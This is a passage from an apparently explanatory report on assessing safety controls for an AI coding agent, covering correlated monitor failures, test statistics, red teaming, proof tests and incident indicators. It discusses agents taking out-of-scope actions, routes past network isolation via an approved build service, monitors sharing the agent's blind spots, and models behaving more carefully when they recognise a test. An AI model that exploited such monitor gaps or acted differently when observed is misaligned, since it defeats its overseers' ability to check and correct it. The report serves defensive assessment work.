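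Littlewood describes the same effect in a pair of emergency cooling pumps. If one pump fails to start, conditions are probably bad for pumps of that type, so the other is more likely to fail as well. In the extreme case, the pumps either both work or both fail under any given conditions, so the spare is useless.

### What a second control is still worth

Controls fail together less often if different inputs are hard for each one. In the example, if the second monitor had trouble with a different 4% of commands, the two would never miss the same attempt, which is better than if they failed independently. Littlewood shows that this is possible in theory if a designer forces the teams to use different methods, because what is hard with one method may be easy with another.

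The company's original controls already differ in this way, since the isolation checks addresses while the monitor reads commands. In *Design Diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) discuss a similar arrangement for shutting down a nuclear reactor, in which one channel measures temperature and another measures pressure. They consider this an effective way to pursue high reliability, but still expect the channels to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

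The controls use different information, but some attempts are hard for both to stop. Suppose that one attempt in ten goes through the approved build service, where the isolation can't stop it. Only the monitor can then stop those 240 attempts a year. If it misses 1% of them, 2.4 a year get through, which is already ten times the total that the company calculated by assuming independence. If these attempts also look more ordinary and the monitor misses 10% of them, 24 a year get through.

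The later research still leaves the company reason to use a second control. When either of two controls can block an action by itself, the pair can't miss more attempts than the better control would alone, provided that neither interferes with the other. *Modeling software design diversity* (2001), by the same three researchers, finds clear evidence that diversity makes software more reliable, but no agreement on how much. In *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?* (1997), Hatton argues from Knight and Leveson's data that several average programs may well beat one good one, and that their advantage probably grows as the individual programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues compared two experiments and found opposite results on whether better programs gain more from being combined. So diversity seems to be a good engineering choice whose benefit nobody can calculate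 in advance.

### What AI controls share

The company can look for shared causes before anything fails. The table lists five.

| What the controls share | How they could fail together | What would help to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Two monitors run on the same model and misread a task's scope in the same way | Use a model from another developer, or a simple program where one is good enough |
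| Training set | Two developers trained their models on much the same text, so both models have the same misconception | Compare the models' errors, and keep at least one control that isn't learned |
| Cloud configuration | A mistake in one settings file opens the network and switches off the monitor | Keep the settings in separate files, under separate administrator accounts |
| The team's picture of the threat | Nobody thinks of the build service, so engineers approve its address and don't tell the monitor to watch it | Have outsiders review the controls and invent test cases |
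| Management system | Before a deadline, a manager postpones repairs to both controls | Give somebody outside the project the authority to refuse |

Sharing a base model can also make the monitor more likely to fail when the hazard occurs. If the agent and the monitor run on the same model, the agent may act outside its scope because it misunderstands that scope, and the monitor may accept the action because it shares the misunderstanding. An update by the model's developer could suddenly change both the agent and the monitor.

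For unlisted failures, the most important thing the controls share is probably the team's understanding of the threat. Layers are supposed to catch what the team forgot, but the team that forgot the build service also wrote the approved list and the monitor's instructions, so both may have the same gap. A third control from the same people might have it too. This is a good reason to bring in outsiders, even if they know less about the system.

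The stop procedure relies on the monitor's alerts. Until the procedure has another source of alarm, the company can't multiply the other two controls' failure probabilities by a third small probability for it.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

Buying a monitor from a different developer is sensible, but it removes only part of the overlap in errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of over 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models made more similar errors when they shared a developer or an architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. Upgrading two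 monitors to the best models available might therefore increase the overlap in their errors, though each would miss less.

Other measurements also show that different models tend to make the same mistakes. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models from different developers, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. One of the three was GPT-4o, an old model by 2026, so the exact figure may not hold for current models.

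In the test closest to a monitor's job, Kim and colleagues had one model mark the answers of others. The marking model accepted wrong answers that matched its own, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own developer. This is worrying for a company whose agent and monitor come from the same developer, since a monitor is most useful when it rejects the agent's mistakes.

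The company can't use any of these percentages as β in its formula. The 60% and the 87% describe which wrong answer models choose when both are wrong, but the company needs to know how often one monitor fails when the other has failed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) comes closer by taking all the comparisons in which at least one of two models is wrong and measuring the share in which both give the same wrong answer. But exam questions are still very different from an agent's commands. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that two AI monitors fail independently, but it can't replace a measurement on the company's own monitors.

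How the company combines the monitors' verdicts also matters. In the legal test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Yet at least one model had the right answer on 98.4%. The company can hold back an action whenever any monitor flags it, instead of waiting for a majority. This catches bad actions that only one monitor recognizes, but it adds false alarms. If each monitor wrongly holds back 1 in 1,000 of the agent's 100,000 monthly actions, two monitors could produce up to 200 false alarms a month, and 15 up to 1,500. The engineers could probably handle the alarms from two or three monitors at most.

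### Before multiplying the probabilities

Anyone who has to judge the company's figures should start from the failure rate of the better control alone. For attempts that both controls are supposed to stop, this rate is 1 in 100, or 24 a year, and using it doesn't require assuming that the controls fail independently. The company should have to justify any lower figure.

The company should first separate the attempts that both controls can stop from those that only one can. Multiplying the controls' failure rates makes no sense for requests through the build service, where the isolation always fails. The company should also list the shared causes of failure, preferably with a check by somebody who did not build the controls. Different product names are not enough to show that controls fail independently. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) argues that, in systems where several AI validators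 vote, diversity has to be measured rather than assumed from the number of nominally different validators.

The most useful evidence comes from a joint test, in which the company runs both controls on the same attempts, without letting either stop an attempt from reaching the other, and checks how often the isolation fails on attempts the monitor missed. If the failures are independent, the isolation should fail on about 1 in 100 of these. With a β of 0.1, it would fail on about 11 in 100. The monitor misses only about 24 attempts a year in live operation, so the company has to add invented attempts, including many hard ones. It should report the results for each kind of attempt separately, since an average over mostly easy attempts can obscure the few on which both controls fail.

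Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. A claim of 1 in 10,000 is much weaker and may be testable for listed failures. An assessor should be far more suspicious if the company multiplies the failure probabilities of four or five controls to reach 1 in a billion.

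Without joint results, the company needs a pessimistic assumption. Littlewood thinks only conservative assumptions should be allowed in safety-critical claims when nobody can measure what diversity has achieved. The company could use a β of 0.4, the top of the range he cites, and plan for about ten uncaught attempts a year. That might be too pessimistic for two controls as different as the isolation and the monitor. For two monitors built on similar language models, it could still be too optimistic, so I would give the second monitor no credit until somebody had tested them together.

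The company has to repeat the joint test whenever it replaces the model behind the agent or the monitor, because different commands may be hard for the new model. No joint test covers causes that nobody has listed, so for those the assessor should count only the isolation, and only for direct connections. The figure therefore stays at 1 in 100 even if the company adds more monitors.

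## Testing controls, and what clean tests show

The company has so far only assumed that its monitor misses 1 in 100 out-of-scope actions. A tester can check this by sending the monitor out-of-scope actions and counting how many get through. The best possible result is a clean test, in which the monitor catches every one. A clean test of ten actions proves little, but it is harder to say how many actions would be enough.

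### How many clean tests a claim needs

Suppose the monitor misses a share p of out-of-scope actions, and each test is independent of the others. The monitor then has a chance of 1 − p of catching each action, so its chance of catching all n of them is

(1 − p)^n

A monitor that misses 1 in 100 would still catch 50 out of 50 actions about 61% of the time, so 50 clean tests hardly count against it. With 299 tests, the chance drops just below 5%. A tester who sees 299 clean results can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 1 in 100. For other claims, setting the chance to 0.05 gives

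n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

| Claimed miss rate | Clean tests needed at 95% confidence | Time for the agent to make that many attempts, at 200 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | A month and a half |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | Over 12 years |

The company can't wait 12 years for evidence, because AI developers replace their models every few months. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) points out that testing supports a reliability claim only if it is done on the same version of the software. The company therefore has to construct most of its tests.

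The 95% means that a monitor that misses 1 in 100 or more would pass a test of this length at most one time in 20, not that the monitor has a 95% chance of meeting its standard. So if the company keeps adjusting and retesting a poor monitor, it should expect a clean result eventually, even if the adjustments achieve nothing.

A good monitor can also fail this test. One that misses 1 in 200, half the rate the company tolerates, has a 78% chance of at least one miss in 299 tests. To allow for this, the company can plan a longer test that permits one miss. It would need 473 tests to support the same claim, and it has to choose that number before it sees any results.

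After repairing the fault behind a miss, engineers can restart the test count from zero, or they can keep the failure in the record and assume that the repair changed nothing. The second option is more cautious, according to earlier work cited in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025). In one of the paper's examples, software must handle 4,602 demands in a row correctly to show a 99% chance of handling the next 46. If it fails once, it needs 9,229 demands in all. This may seem unfair when the repair fixed a simple bug, but it seems about right for a monitor built on a language model, since retraining the model to catch one kind of action may make it worse at catching another.

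### Tests that don't resemble real attempts

The formula works only if the tests resemble the attempts that the monitor will face in use. Ideally, the tester would draw them at random from real attempts. Even then, a short test can easily leave out a rare kind. If one kind of failure makes up 1 in 1,000 attempts, the chance that 300 random tests include no example of it is

0.999^300 ≈ 74%

A monitor that always misses this kind could therefore pass. The overall claim could still be true, because missing 1 attempt in 1,000 is compatible with a miss rate below 1 in 100. But the rare kind may do the most harm, so the company's standard also requires the monitor to catch at least 95% of each listed kind. To show this at 95% confidence, the tester needs 59 clean tests of each kind, however rare it is in use.

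An unlisted kind is worse, because the tests leave it out altogether. Suppose that a tenth of real attempts go through the build service, that nobody has written a test for them, and that the monitor misses them all. The tests may correctly show that it misses less than 1% of the rest. Its real miss rate could still be as high as

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100% = 10.9%

More tests of the listed kinds can reduce only the first term.

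Made-up tests also tend to resemble each other. Suppose a language model writes the company's 300 tests by producing ten variations on each of 30 ideas. If the monitor always catches either all ten variations or none, the 300 tests provide only as much evidence as 30. Thirty clean results support only the claim that the miss rate is below 9.5%.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) examines how much doubts about the independence of tests should matter. In its example, an assessor wants to know whether a system fails less than once in 10,000 demands. The assessor mostly believes that the tests are independent but gives a 5% chance that successes come in clusters. As the system passes more tests without failing, the assessor's confidence in it rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

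This result is strange but makes sense, because an unreliable system can pass any number of tests if their results depend on each other strongly enough. The tests might all be too easy, for example, or the scoring might overlook failures. Either flaw would produce a very long clean run, so such a run gradually strengthens the suspicion that the tests are flawed. The calculation assumes the worst that is consistent with the assessor's beliefs, and an assessor who can rule out easy tests and faulty scoring need not lower their confidence as far as it implies. But it suggests that after a long clean run, the company would learn more by examining its tests than by adding more.

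### Why testing can't show very high reliability

A miss rate of 1 in 100 is a modest target compared with aviation's, which is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that no feasible amount of testing can show that software meets a target as strict as aviation's.

Suppose a program has run for T hours without failing, and the assessor has no other reason to think it good or bad. In their model, the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is

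T / (T + t)

A period of testing without failure supports only an even chance of an equally long period without failure afterwards. A thousand clean hours support an even chance of another thousand, and an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing. Bloomfield and Rushby put this at about 115,000 years, or more than a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

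Repairing faults as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini compared the total testing time for one command and control system with the estimated average time to its next failure. Testing time was 22 times as long after 40 failures and repairs, and 70 times as long after 130. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. One such fault hardly matters, but a large program may contain many.

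The argument also applies to AI. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, estimate that a system would need to run for 300 million hours without a failure before its record in use could justify SIL 4, the highest safety integrity level. They think this much experience is hard to accumulate, so assessors have to analyse the AI model itself. That is reasonable for the simple statistical model in their example, but nobody can yet do it for a large language model.

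Other writers have since read a fixed limit into the 1993 paper, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set one, and that the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence someone can realistically collect. They add that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the scoring now matter more. The company can easily check its own scoring by running the whole test with the monitor switched off. If the score isn't zero, the earlier results can't be used.

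The protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station was meant to fail at most once in 10 million demands, according to Littlewood and Strigini. Testing can't confirm a rate that low, but it can support the separate targets that Salako and Zhao report for the system's two parts, which were one failure in 1,000 demands for the software-based system and one in 10,000 for the hardwired backup. These multiply to 1 in 10 million, but that would be the real failure rate only if the two parts failed independently, and the experiments on separately written programs give little reason to assume that.

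### Adding what the assessor already believes

An assessor usually knows something about a system before testing it, and Bayesian inference is the standard way to combine that knowledge with test results. The assessor states a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible failure rates, and updates it using the results. But few people can honestly state a complete prior. Someone may be fairly sure that a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 but have no view on whether 1 in 5,000 is more likely than 1 in 50,000.

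In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the part of the prior they can justify, then draws the weakest conclusion that any complete prior consistent with that part would support. Salako and Zhao give the example of an assessor who is 90% confident that a system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, partly because its developers had to meet the strict requirements of SIL 3.

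Suppose an assessor has the same belief about the company's monitor and wants to claim a miss rate of at most 1 in 100. The worst complete prior puts the 90% at exactly 1 in 1,000, because among the good miss rates this one is the least likely to produce clean tests. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 100, because among the unacceptable miss rates this one is the most likely to get through. After n clean tests, the assessor's confidence in the claim is

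(0.9 × 0.999^n) / (0.9 × 0.999^n + 0.1 × 0.99^n)

The assessor's probability that the claim is true reaches 95% after 83 clean tests, whereas the company needed 299 without a prior. The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the company's 95% is not a probability that the claim is true. The reduction depends entirely on the prior. An assessor who starts at 50% needs 326 clean tests, and one who starts at 95% needs none, because they have already assumed the conclusion.

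Specifying only part of a prior can greatly increase the number of clean tests needed. The 4,602 demands in Salako and Muhammad's example came from a complete prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely. They then kept only its probabilities that the failure rate is below 1 in a million, between that and 1 in 10,000, or above 1 in 10,000. Under the worst prior that fits those probabilities, the software needs 46,861 clean demands to support the same claim, about ten times as many, because the calculation no longer relies on the unjustified assumption that failure rates within each range are equally likely.

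Bloomfield and Rushby use the method to explain how engineers can have more confidence in aircraft software than tests alone would justify. If engineers are 95% confident that a program contains no faults, then after n hours without a failure they can expect it to run for another 10n hours without one. But before testing, they already gave it at least a 95% chance of running that long, because a program without faults never fails. In the worst case, the n clean hours raise this chance only to about 96%. Nearly all of the confidence comes from the prior, so the prior has to rest on good evidence.

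For aircraft software, that evidence comes from traditional assurance and a long record of similar programs, but Bloomfield and Rushby warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for the method. The company's best substitute would be a record of earlier monitors. If a way of working has succeeded in all n past cases, Littlewood and Strigini estimate the chance that it succeeds again as (n + 1) / (n + 2), assuming no prior knowledge and a new case like the old ones. Eight successes out of eight would give the 90% that the assessor needs. But to know that each of the eight monitors had missed fewer than 1 in 1,000, the company would have needed about 3,000 clean tests on each, and the record would save only 216 tests on the ninth. Unless the company has better evidence, it should run all 299 tests on the ninth.

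### Testing on failures the builders haven't seen

So far the tests have used failures the company already knows about. The company can also test how its monitor handles kinds of failure that the monitor's builders did not have in mind.

Developers of machine-learning systems routinely keep back some data for testing. Lohn (2020) points out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that they almost always draw it at random from the same collection as the training data. The test data therefore contains new examples of familiar kinds and indicates little about how the system handles unfamiliar ones. In a withheld-category test, the developer keeps back every example of one kind. For example, the company could remove every case of an outsider hiding instructions in a document from the material its engineers use to build and tune the monitor, then test the finished monitor on those cases. It could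 repeat this for each listed kind, building a new version of the monitor each time.

Suppose these versions catch 99% of the kinds they were built for but, on average, only 70% of the kind that was missing. The company's log suggested that about 6% of next month's attempts would be of new kinds. If the monitor misses 30% of those, its overall miss rate is

0.94 × 1% + 0.06 × 30% ≈ 2.7%

This is nearly three times what the company tolerates. The new kinds make up only 6% of the attempts but cause about two-thirds of the misses. A test using only the listed kinds would not have shown any of this.

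The real figure for unlisted failures is probably worse than 30%, because the company can withhold only kinds that somebody has already recognised. Also, a language model may have been trained on text about hidden instructions before the company used it, and the company can't undo that training. The test is therefore most useful for comparing monitors. If one design catches 90% of withheld kinds and another catches 50%, the first is the better choice against unlisted failures, even if both catch 99% of the listed ones.

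The number of different kinds of action tested also limits what clean tests can show. The company's standard requires the monitor to flag at least 80% of out-of-scope actions of unfamiliar kinds. By the formula, 14 clean tests would support that rate at 95% confidence, but each test must use a different kind of action, because 14 versions of the same trick would show only that the monitor can recognise that trick.

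### Breaking a control on purpose

In fault insertion, testers deliberately damage a control, or something it depends on, and watch what happens. They might cut the monitor's log from 30 days to 10, delay its alerts, or add a wrong address to the network isolation's approved list. The company's standard specifies what should happen in some of these cases; for instance, the monitor should hold back every action if its log is incomplete.

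This is useful against unlisted failures because many causes have the same effect. A log may be too short because the agent changed a setting, because a disk filled up, or for some reason nobody has imagined. The tester doesn't need to know the reason and can simply shorten the log to see how the monitor responds. There are far fewer possible effects than causes. A monitor's answer can be late, missing or wrong, and so can each piece of information it reads.

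The method works less well for wrong answers than for missing ones. Somebody should notice within hours if testers make the monitor approve everything, but perhaps nobody will if they make it slightly worse at reading long commands. An unlisted fault in a learned system could easily be a slight decline of this kind. Testers can at least measure how bad the monitor has to become before anyone reacts. They might replace its answer with "approve" in 1% of cases, then 5%, then 20%, and record how long the engineers take to notice each time.

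Testers usually insert one fault at a time, so they miss failures that require two at once. Ten possible faults make 45 pairs, which an automated test could cover, but 120 groups of three. A sensible place to start is with pairs that share a cause, such as a settings file that affects both the isolation and the monitor.

The company should run all of these tests on a copy of the system that has no access to real customer data. Even then it has to be careful, because the isolation can fail, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

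### Independent red teams

A red team can look for failures that the company's engineers overlooked. Its members should come from outside the group that built the controls and start without the company's list of failure modes. Otherwise, they will tend to search where the engineers have already looked. A team unaware of the build service's good reputation might well try to send a request through it.

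If the team gets an action past the controls, the company knows it has a gap and can add a new kind of failure to its list. A clean report is much harder to interpret. The formula for clean tests doesn't apply, because an attacker's attempts are not a random sample of what the agent does in ordinary use. Fifty failed attacks by people who misunderstood the network may be weaker evidence than five by people who knew it well. Bloomfield and Rushby say that red-teaming, random testing and similar checks on AI deliver very low confidence, and they call for theories connecting what a test measures to a usable claim.

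One remedy is to test the red team. Suppose the company leaves five known weaknesses in the copy of the system that the team attacks, without telling the team. If the team finds four of them and nothing else, its report is fairly reassuring about weaknesses that are similarly hard to find. If it finds only one, the company has learned mainly that the team needed more time, better access or different skills. The planted weaknesses have to be realistic, which is difficult because the engineers who choose them will naturally choose the kinds they already know about.

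The company should also record how long the team worked, what access it had and how many different approaches it tried. Without these details, a clean report from a two-day exercise looks the same as one from a two-month exercise.

The company shouldn't treat the red team's success rate as a forecast of its monthly misses, because the team finds elaborate attacks that would never happen by accident. Managers sometimes object that red teams therefore exaggerate the danger. That is fair for accidental failures, but not for outsiders who want to get in, because they will look for elaborate attacks too.

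### Checking that a control is switched on

Even an excellent monitor does nothing if somebody has switched it off. In the process industries, a proof test is a periodic test of a normally idle safety function, meant to reveal failures that would otherwise stay hidden until people needed the function. For example, operators start offshore firewater pumps every week.

If a control fails silently at a rate of λ times a year, and somebody tests and restores it every T years, each failure lasts for half the interval on average. The share of time for which the control is out of action is therefore about

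λ × T / 2

Suppose that once a year something, such as an expired password or a change to a settings file, disconnects the monitor, and actions run without a check. If the company tests the monitor once a month, it will be disconnected for about half a month a year, and 100 out-of-scope attempts will go unread. That is about four times the 24 a year that a working monitor misses. With a daily test, only about three would go unread. For this company, more frequent proof tests would help far more than a better monitor.

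In a very simple version of the test, a program sends, once a day or once an hour, a harmless action that is clearly out of scope, and checks that the monitor holds it back and that the alert reaches the engineer on duty. Because the test covers the whole path from action to alert, it can reveal a break anywhere on that path, including one whose cause nobody has listed. Misconfigured environments contributed to AI incidents in 2026, so this may be the most valuable test for the effort it takes.

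A proof test covers only the path it uses. If the company's programmers run the agent on 50 machines and the test action always comes from the same one, the test would still pass if the monitor were disconnected from the other 49. The company should send test actions from all 50. The test also doesn't measure the monitor's judgement, since even a very poor monitor would catch an action that is obviously out of scope.

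### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a fire pump, which works the same way in a test as in a fire, a language model may behave more carefully when it notices that it is being tested than it would in real work. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and models have sometimes remarked in their written reasoning that they were in one. The clues can be obvious, such as a customer database with only twelve customers or a password left in an open file.

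This matters most for tests of the agent. The company needs to know how often a new agent will attempt an out-of-scope action, because its standard for the monitor depends on that rate. Suppose testers give the agent 299 tasks in which it could easily go out of scope, and it never does. If it recognised 80% of the tasks as tests and behaved well for that reason, only about 60 of the results are evidence of how it will behave in use. Sixty clean results support a rate below about 5%, rather than the rate below 1% that 299 would support.

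The company could run five times as many tests to make up for this, but the 60 tasks the agent didn't recognise as tests are probably not a fair sample. A task that tempts the agent to do something drastic is likely to look more artificial than a routine one, so the agent may recognise the tests that matter most, leaving evidence mainly about routine work. If it recognises every test, no number of clean results is enough. This is the extreme case in Salako and Zhao's calculation, in which a single hidden cause makes all the results clean.

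Testers can make tests harder for a model to recognise by building them from recordings of real tasks, with real file names, ordinary clutter and databases of realistic size. They can also measure how well the model recognises tests by showing it an even mixture of real and invented tasks and asking which are which. If the model is right about half the time, it probably can't tell them apart. If it is right 90% of the time, the invented tasks are unconvincing. However, a model might notice a difference without reporting it, or it might recognise a test when asked but not think about it during a task.

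Testers can also check whether signs of a test change the agent's behaviour by running the same task with and without the obvious clues. If the agent goes out of scope in 1% of runs with the clues and 4% of runs without them, the clues are affecting its behaviour, and the company should use the higher figure. If the rates are the same, the result is encouraging, though a less obvious clue may have been present in both sets of runs. It would be a mistake to train the model to stop mentioning tests in its reasoning, because it might still recognise them, and testers would lose one of their few ways of finding out.

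The monitor could have the same problem, since it is also built on a language model. It might examine an action more closely when it resembles a textbook attack than when a similar action appears in the middle of a long, routine log. Testers can reduce this risk by placing test actions inside copies of real sessions. Tests of network isolation don't need such precautions, because it handles test and real connections identically.

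## Monitoring controls in operation and responding when one fails

In daily use the agent meets situations that nobody thought to test, so the company can learn about failures it hadn't listed by watching how its controls perform. The company has to decide beforehand what to watch and which results should make it stop the agent. Otherwise, an engineer who notices something odd has no good way to tell whether it matters.

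### Leading and lagging indicators

In 2006 Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) published HSG254, a guide to measuring how well chemical plants and similar sites control their major hazards. HSE advises sites to track two indicators for each important control: a leading indicator, which shows whether people are doing the work that keeps the control effective, and a lagging indicator, which shows how often the control has failed to achieve its purpose, including failures that hurt nobody. For a tank that must not overflow, the leading indicator might be the share of alarm tests done on time, and the lagging indicator the number of times the liquid rose above its safe limit.

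The company could choose these indicators for the coding agent:

| Control | Leading indicator | Lagging indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | Share of reviews of the approved list finished on time | Connections to unapproved addresses that got out |
| Monitor | Share of daily test actions that it held back | Out-of-scope actions that it passed and somebody found later |
| Stop and revocation | Share of drills in which the engineer halted the agent within five minutes | Real alerts after which the agent ran for longer than that |

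The two kinds of indicator are most useful when they disagree. If reviews are late and bad connections are getting out, the company knows what to fix. But if every leading indicator is good and somebody still finds customer records on an outside system, the list of failure modes is probably missing something, because people are doing everything the company asked and it isn't enough.

Good results on both are less informative, because most lagging indicators include only the failures that somebody noticed.

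### Scoring events that did no harm

An almost identical event occurred eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a similar nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators there also saw the water level in the pressuriser rise and cut back the emergency pumps. After about twenty minutes they realised what had happened and closed another valve in the same line. The reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. No clear warning reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

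The 1977 event was a precursor, an event that does no serious harm but removes some of the controls that help prevent it. In 1979 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme to find and score such events. Its analysts start with a computer model of the plant's risks. They mark whatever failed in the event as failed, leave everything else at its usual reliability, and calculate the chance that the core would have been damaged. If equipment was out of order for some time, they calculate how much this raised the chance of core damage. An event that scores at least 1 in a million is a precursor, and one that scores at least 1 in 1,000 is a "significant" precursor.

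Davis-Besse also produced one of the highest scores. In 2002 workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold the pressure. The analysts estimated that this and some related faults had raised the chance of core damage by about 6 in 1,000, although nobody had been hurt and the reactor had run normally. The figure is rough because they had to judge how likely the lining was to burst.

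The company can score its own events by estimating how likely the remaining controls were to fail too. Suppose the monitor misses a direct connection to an unapproved address and the isolation blocks it. If the two controls fail independently, the score is 1 in 100. If a tenth of their failures have a shared cause, it is about 11 in 100. Now suppose the monitor stops an action that was going through the build service, where nothing else would have stopped it. If the monitor misses one in ten such actions, the score is 10 in 100, even though the monitor worked this time.

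A control that is out of order for a long time can score much higher. If the monitor is disconnected for half a month, about 100 attempts face only the isolation. Even if all of them are direct connections, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

A log of actual harm might show nothing for any of these events, whereas the scores show the company which to investigate first.

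Unlisted failures are hard to score because the model of the plant contains only what its analysts thought of. When an event doesn't fit the model, they have to extend the model before they can score it. The company can use a simpler rule and, when an event doesn't match any line on the bowtie, give credit only to controls that work whatever the cause. Most such events will then get high scores, which is sensible until somebody understands them.

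### Indicators that test the safety case

UL 4600 is a standard for judging the safety of self-driving cars and other autonomous products. UL, an American standards organisation, first published it in 2020. A developer who follows it writes a safety case and attaches safety performance indicators to the claims in it. Each indicator compares a measurement with a limit, and if the measurement exceeds the limit, the claim is false or at least in doubt.

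For example, a developer might claim that its cars almost never pass within a metre of a pedestrian, and set a limit on how often they may do so. If the cars exceed that limit, something is wrong with the safety case, even if they haven't hit anybody. The cause might be a dirty sensor, a new kind of scooter or a mistake in the original analysis. The developer has to find out which, but can learn that the claim has failed without having listed the cause beforehand.

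The company could make a similar claim about its agent, that every connection leaving the company's network belongs to a task whose scope includes the destination. Each night, a program could compare the network's records with the list of tasks. If the build service had contacted an outside system for the agent, the connection would have no matching task and would appear in the next morning's report. Unlike a checkpoint, this program can't block anything, but the company could set it up in a few days with no risk of interrupting the agent's work.

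An indicator is only useful if its data come from a source other than the control it tests. The company can't use the monitor's own alerts to confirm that the monitor catches 99% of out-of-scope actions, because the actions it missed produced no alerts. The company needs another record, such as the network's logs or the customer database's list of requests, and the agent must not be able to change that record.

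### The rate at which new kinds of failure appear

The company can also count each month's out-of-scope attempts of kinds it has never seen before. Based on its first month's log, it expected about 12 in the second month. If nothing changes, the number should fall as the log grows, perhaps to 8 in the third month and 4 in the sixth.

The number at which the company should halt the agent depends on how well the monitor handles unfamiliar kinds. Suppose, as in the withheld-category test, that it misses 1% of the listed kinds and 30% of new ones. With x attempts of new kinds among 200, it misses

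0.01 × (200 − x) + 0.3 × x = 2 + 0.29x

The company's standard requires a halt if detection falls below 97%, which means more than six misses a month. The formula gives more than six misses once x reaches 14, so the company should halt the agent when 14 of 200 attempts, or 7%, are of new kinds. It should also keep its rule of halting the agent whenever an unlisted kind gets through. That rule works only if somebody notices the action. The count can give an earlier warning because it also includes new kinds that a control stopped.

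With an average of 12, chance alone would produce 14 or more in about one month in three. Such frequent halts would correctly indicate that the company is operating very close to what it can tolerate. Managers would probably want to raise the limit after the second halt, but that would only hide the problem. A better solution is a monitor that misses fewer unfamiliar actions. If it missed 10% of new kinds instead of 30%, the company could wait until 45 of the 200 were new before halting.

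A sudden rise matters even if it stays below the limit. Suppose the company expects 4 attempts of new kinds in the sixth month and sees 11. If nothing had changed, it would see 11 or more only about once in 350 months. Perhaps the programmers have started to use the agent for a different sort of work, or an outsider has begun to probe it. The company should restrict the agent to test servers until it knows what caused the rise.

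A falling count could mean that the company has seen most kinds of failure, or that the agent has found routes nobody is watching.

### When a control falls below its standard

ICMM divides step 9, the response to an underperforming critical control, into three actions. When performance falls below the trigger level, people act immediately, for example by shutting down part of the operation or slowing production. Then they investigate the cause. Finally, they use what they learned to improve the process, which may mean redesigning the control, rewriting its standard or reviewing the list of severe events.

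The investigation may find that performance slipped gradually. ICMM gives the example of a crew that takes longer and longer to drain rainwater from a bund during the wet season. The wall hasn't changed, but the rainwater leaves too little room for the spill the bund was built to hold. The company could have the same problem if the time its engineers spent on each alert shrank a little every month. ICMM also tells sites to report serious findings to the head office, because other sites with the same control may have the same weakness.

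At East Coast Coal, the working group disagreed about how strict the response should be. One member wanted disciplinary action. Others objected that people would then report fewer problems, and that nobody can manage a problem they don't know about. The group decided to have no automatic response in the first year, although line managers still had to fix what they found.

The group was probably right about discipline, but it could have kept some automatic responses. Halting a machine doesn't punish anybody, and if the halt is automatic, the person who reports a problem doesn't have to defend an expensive decision.

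OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a rule of this sort, which the company adopted after the break-in at Hugging Face. For the most serious alerts, the people on call have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Uncertainty is therefore enough to justify a pause, without the proof of necessity that is usually required.

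The rule still depends on people not dismissing real alerts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that its automated checks flagged some flawed training tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The company can check for this by having a second engineer re-examine some dismissed alerts every month and count how many were real.

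### When the company replaces the model

In 1974 a chemical works at Flixborough, in England, exploded and killed 28 people. The plant had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with an improvised pipe, and nobody had properly calculated whether the pipe would hold. Process plants now have formal procedures for such decisions, called management of change. A 1992 US federal rule requires plants that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals to set out, before a change, its technical basis, its effect on safety, how long it will last and who has to authorise it. The plants must also update their procedures and train the people affected before restarting.

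The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", a new part that meets the specification of the old one. A plant can therefore replace a worn valve with an identical one without a review. Nobody can show that a new AI model qualifies for this exemption, even if it fits into the same program and does the same job, because nobody has a full specification of the old model. The company should therefore treat every new model as a change that needs a review, including a small update to the model inside its monitor. If it rents the monitor's model or the monitored model from a developer, it should also ask for notice before any update.

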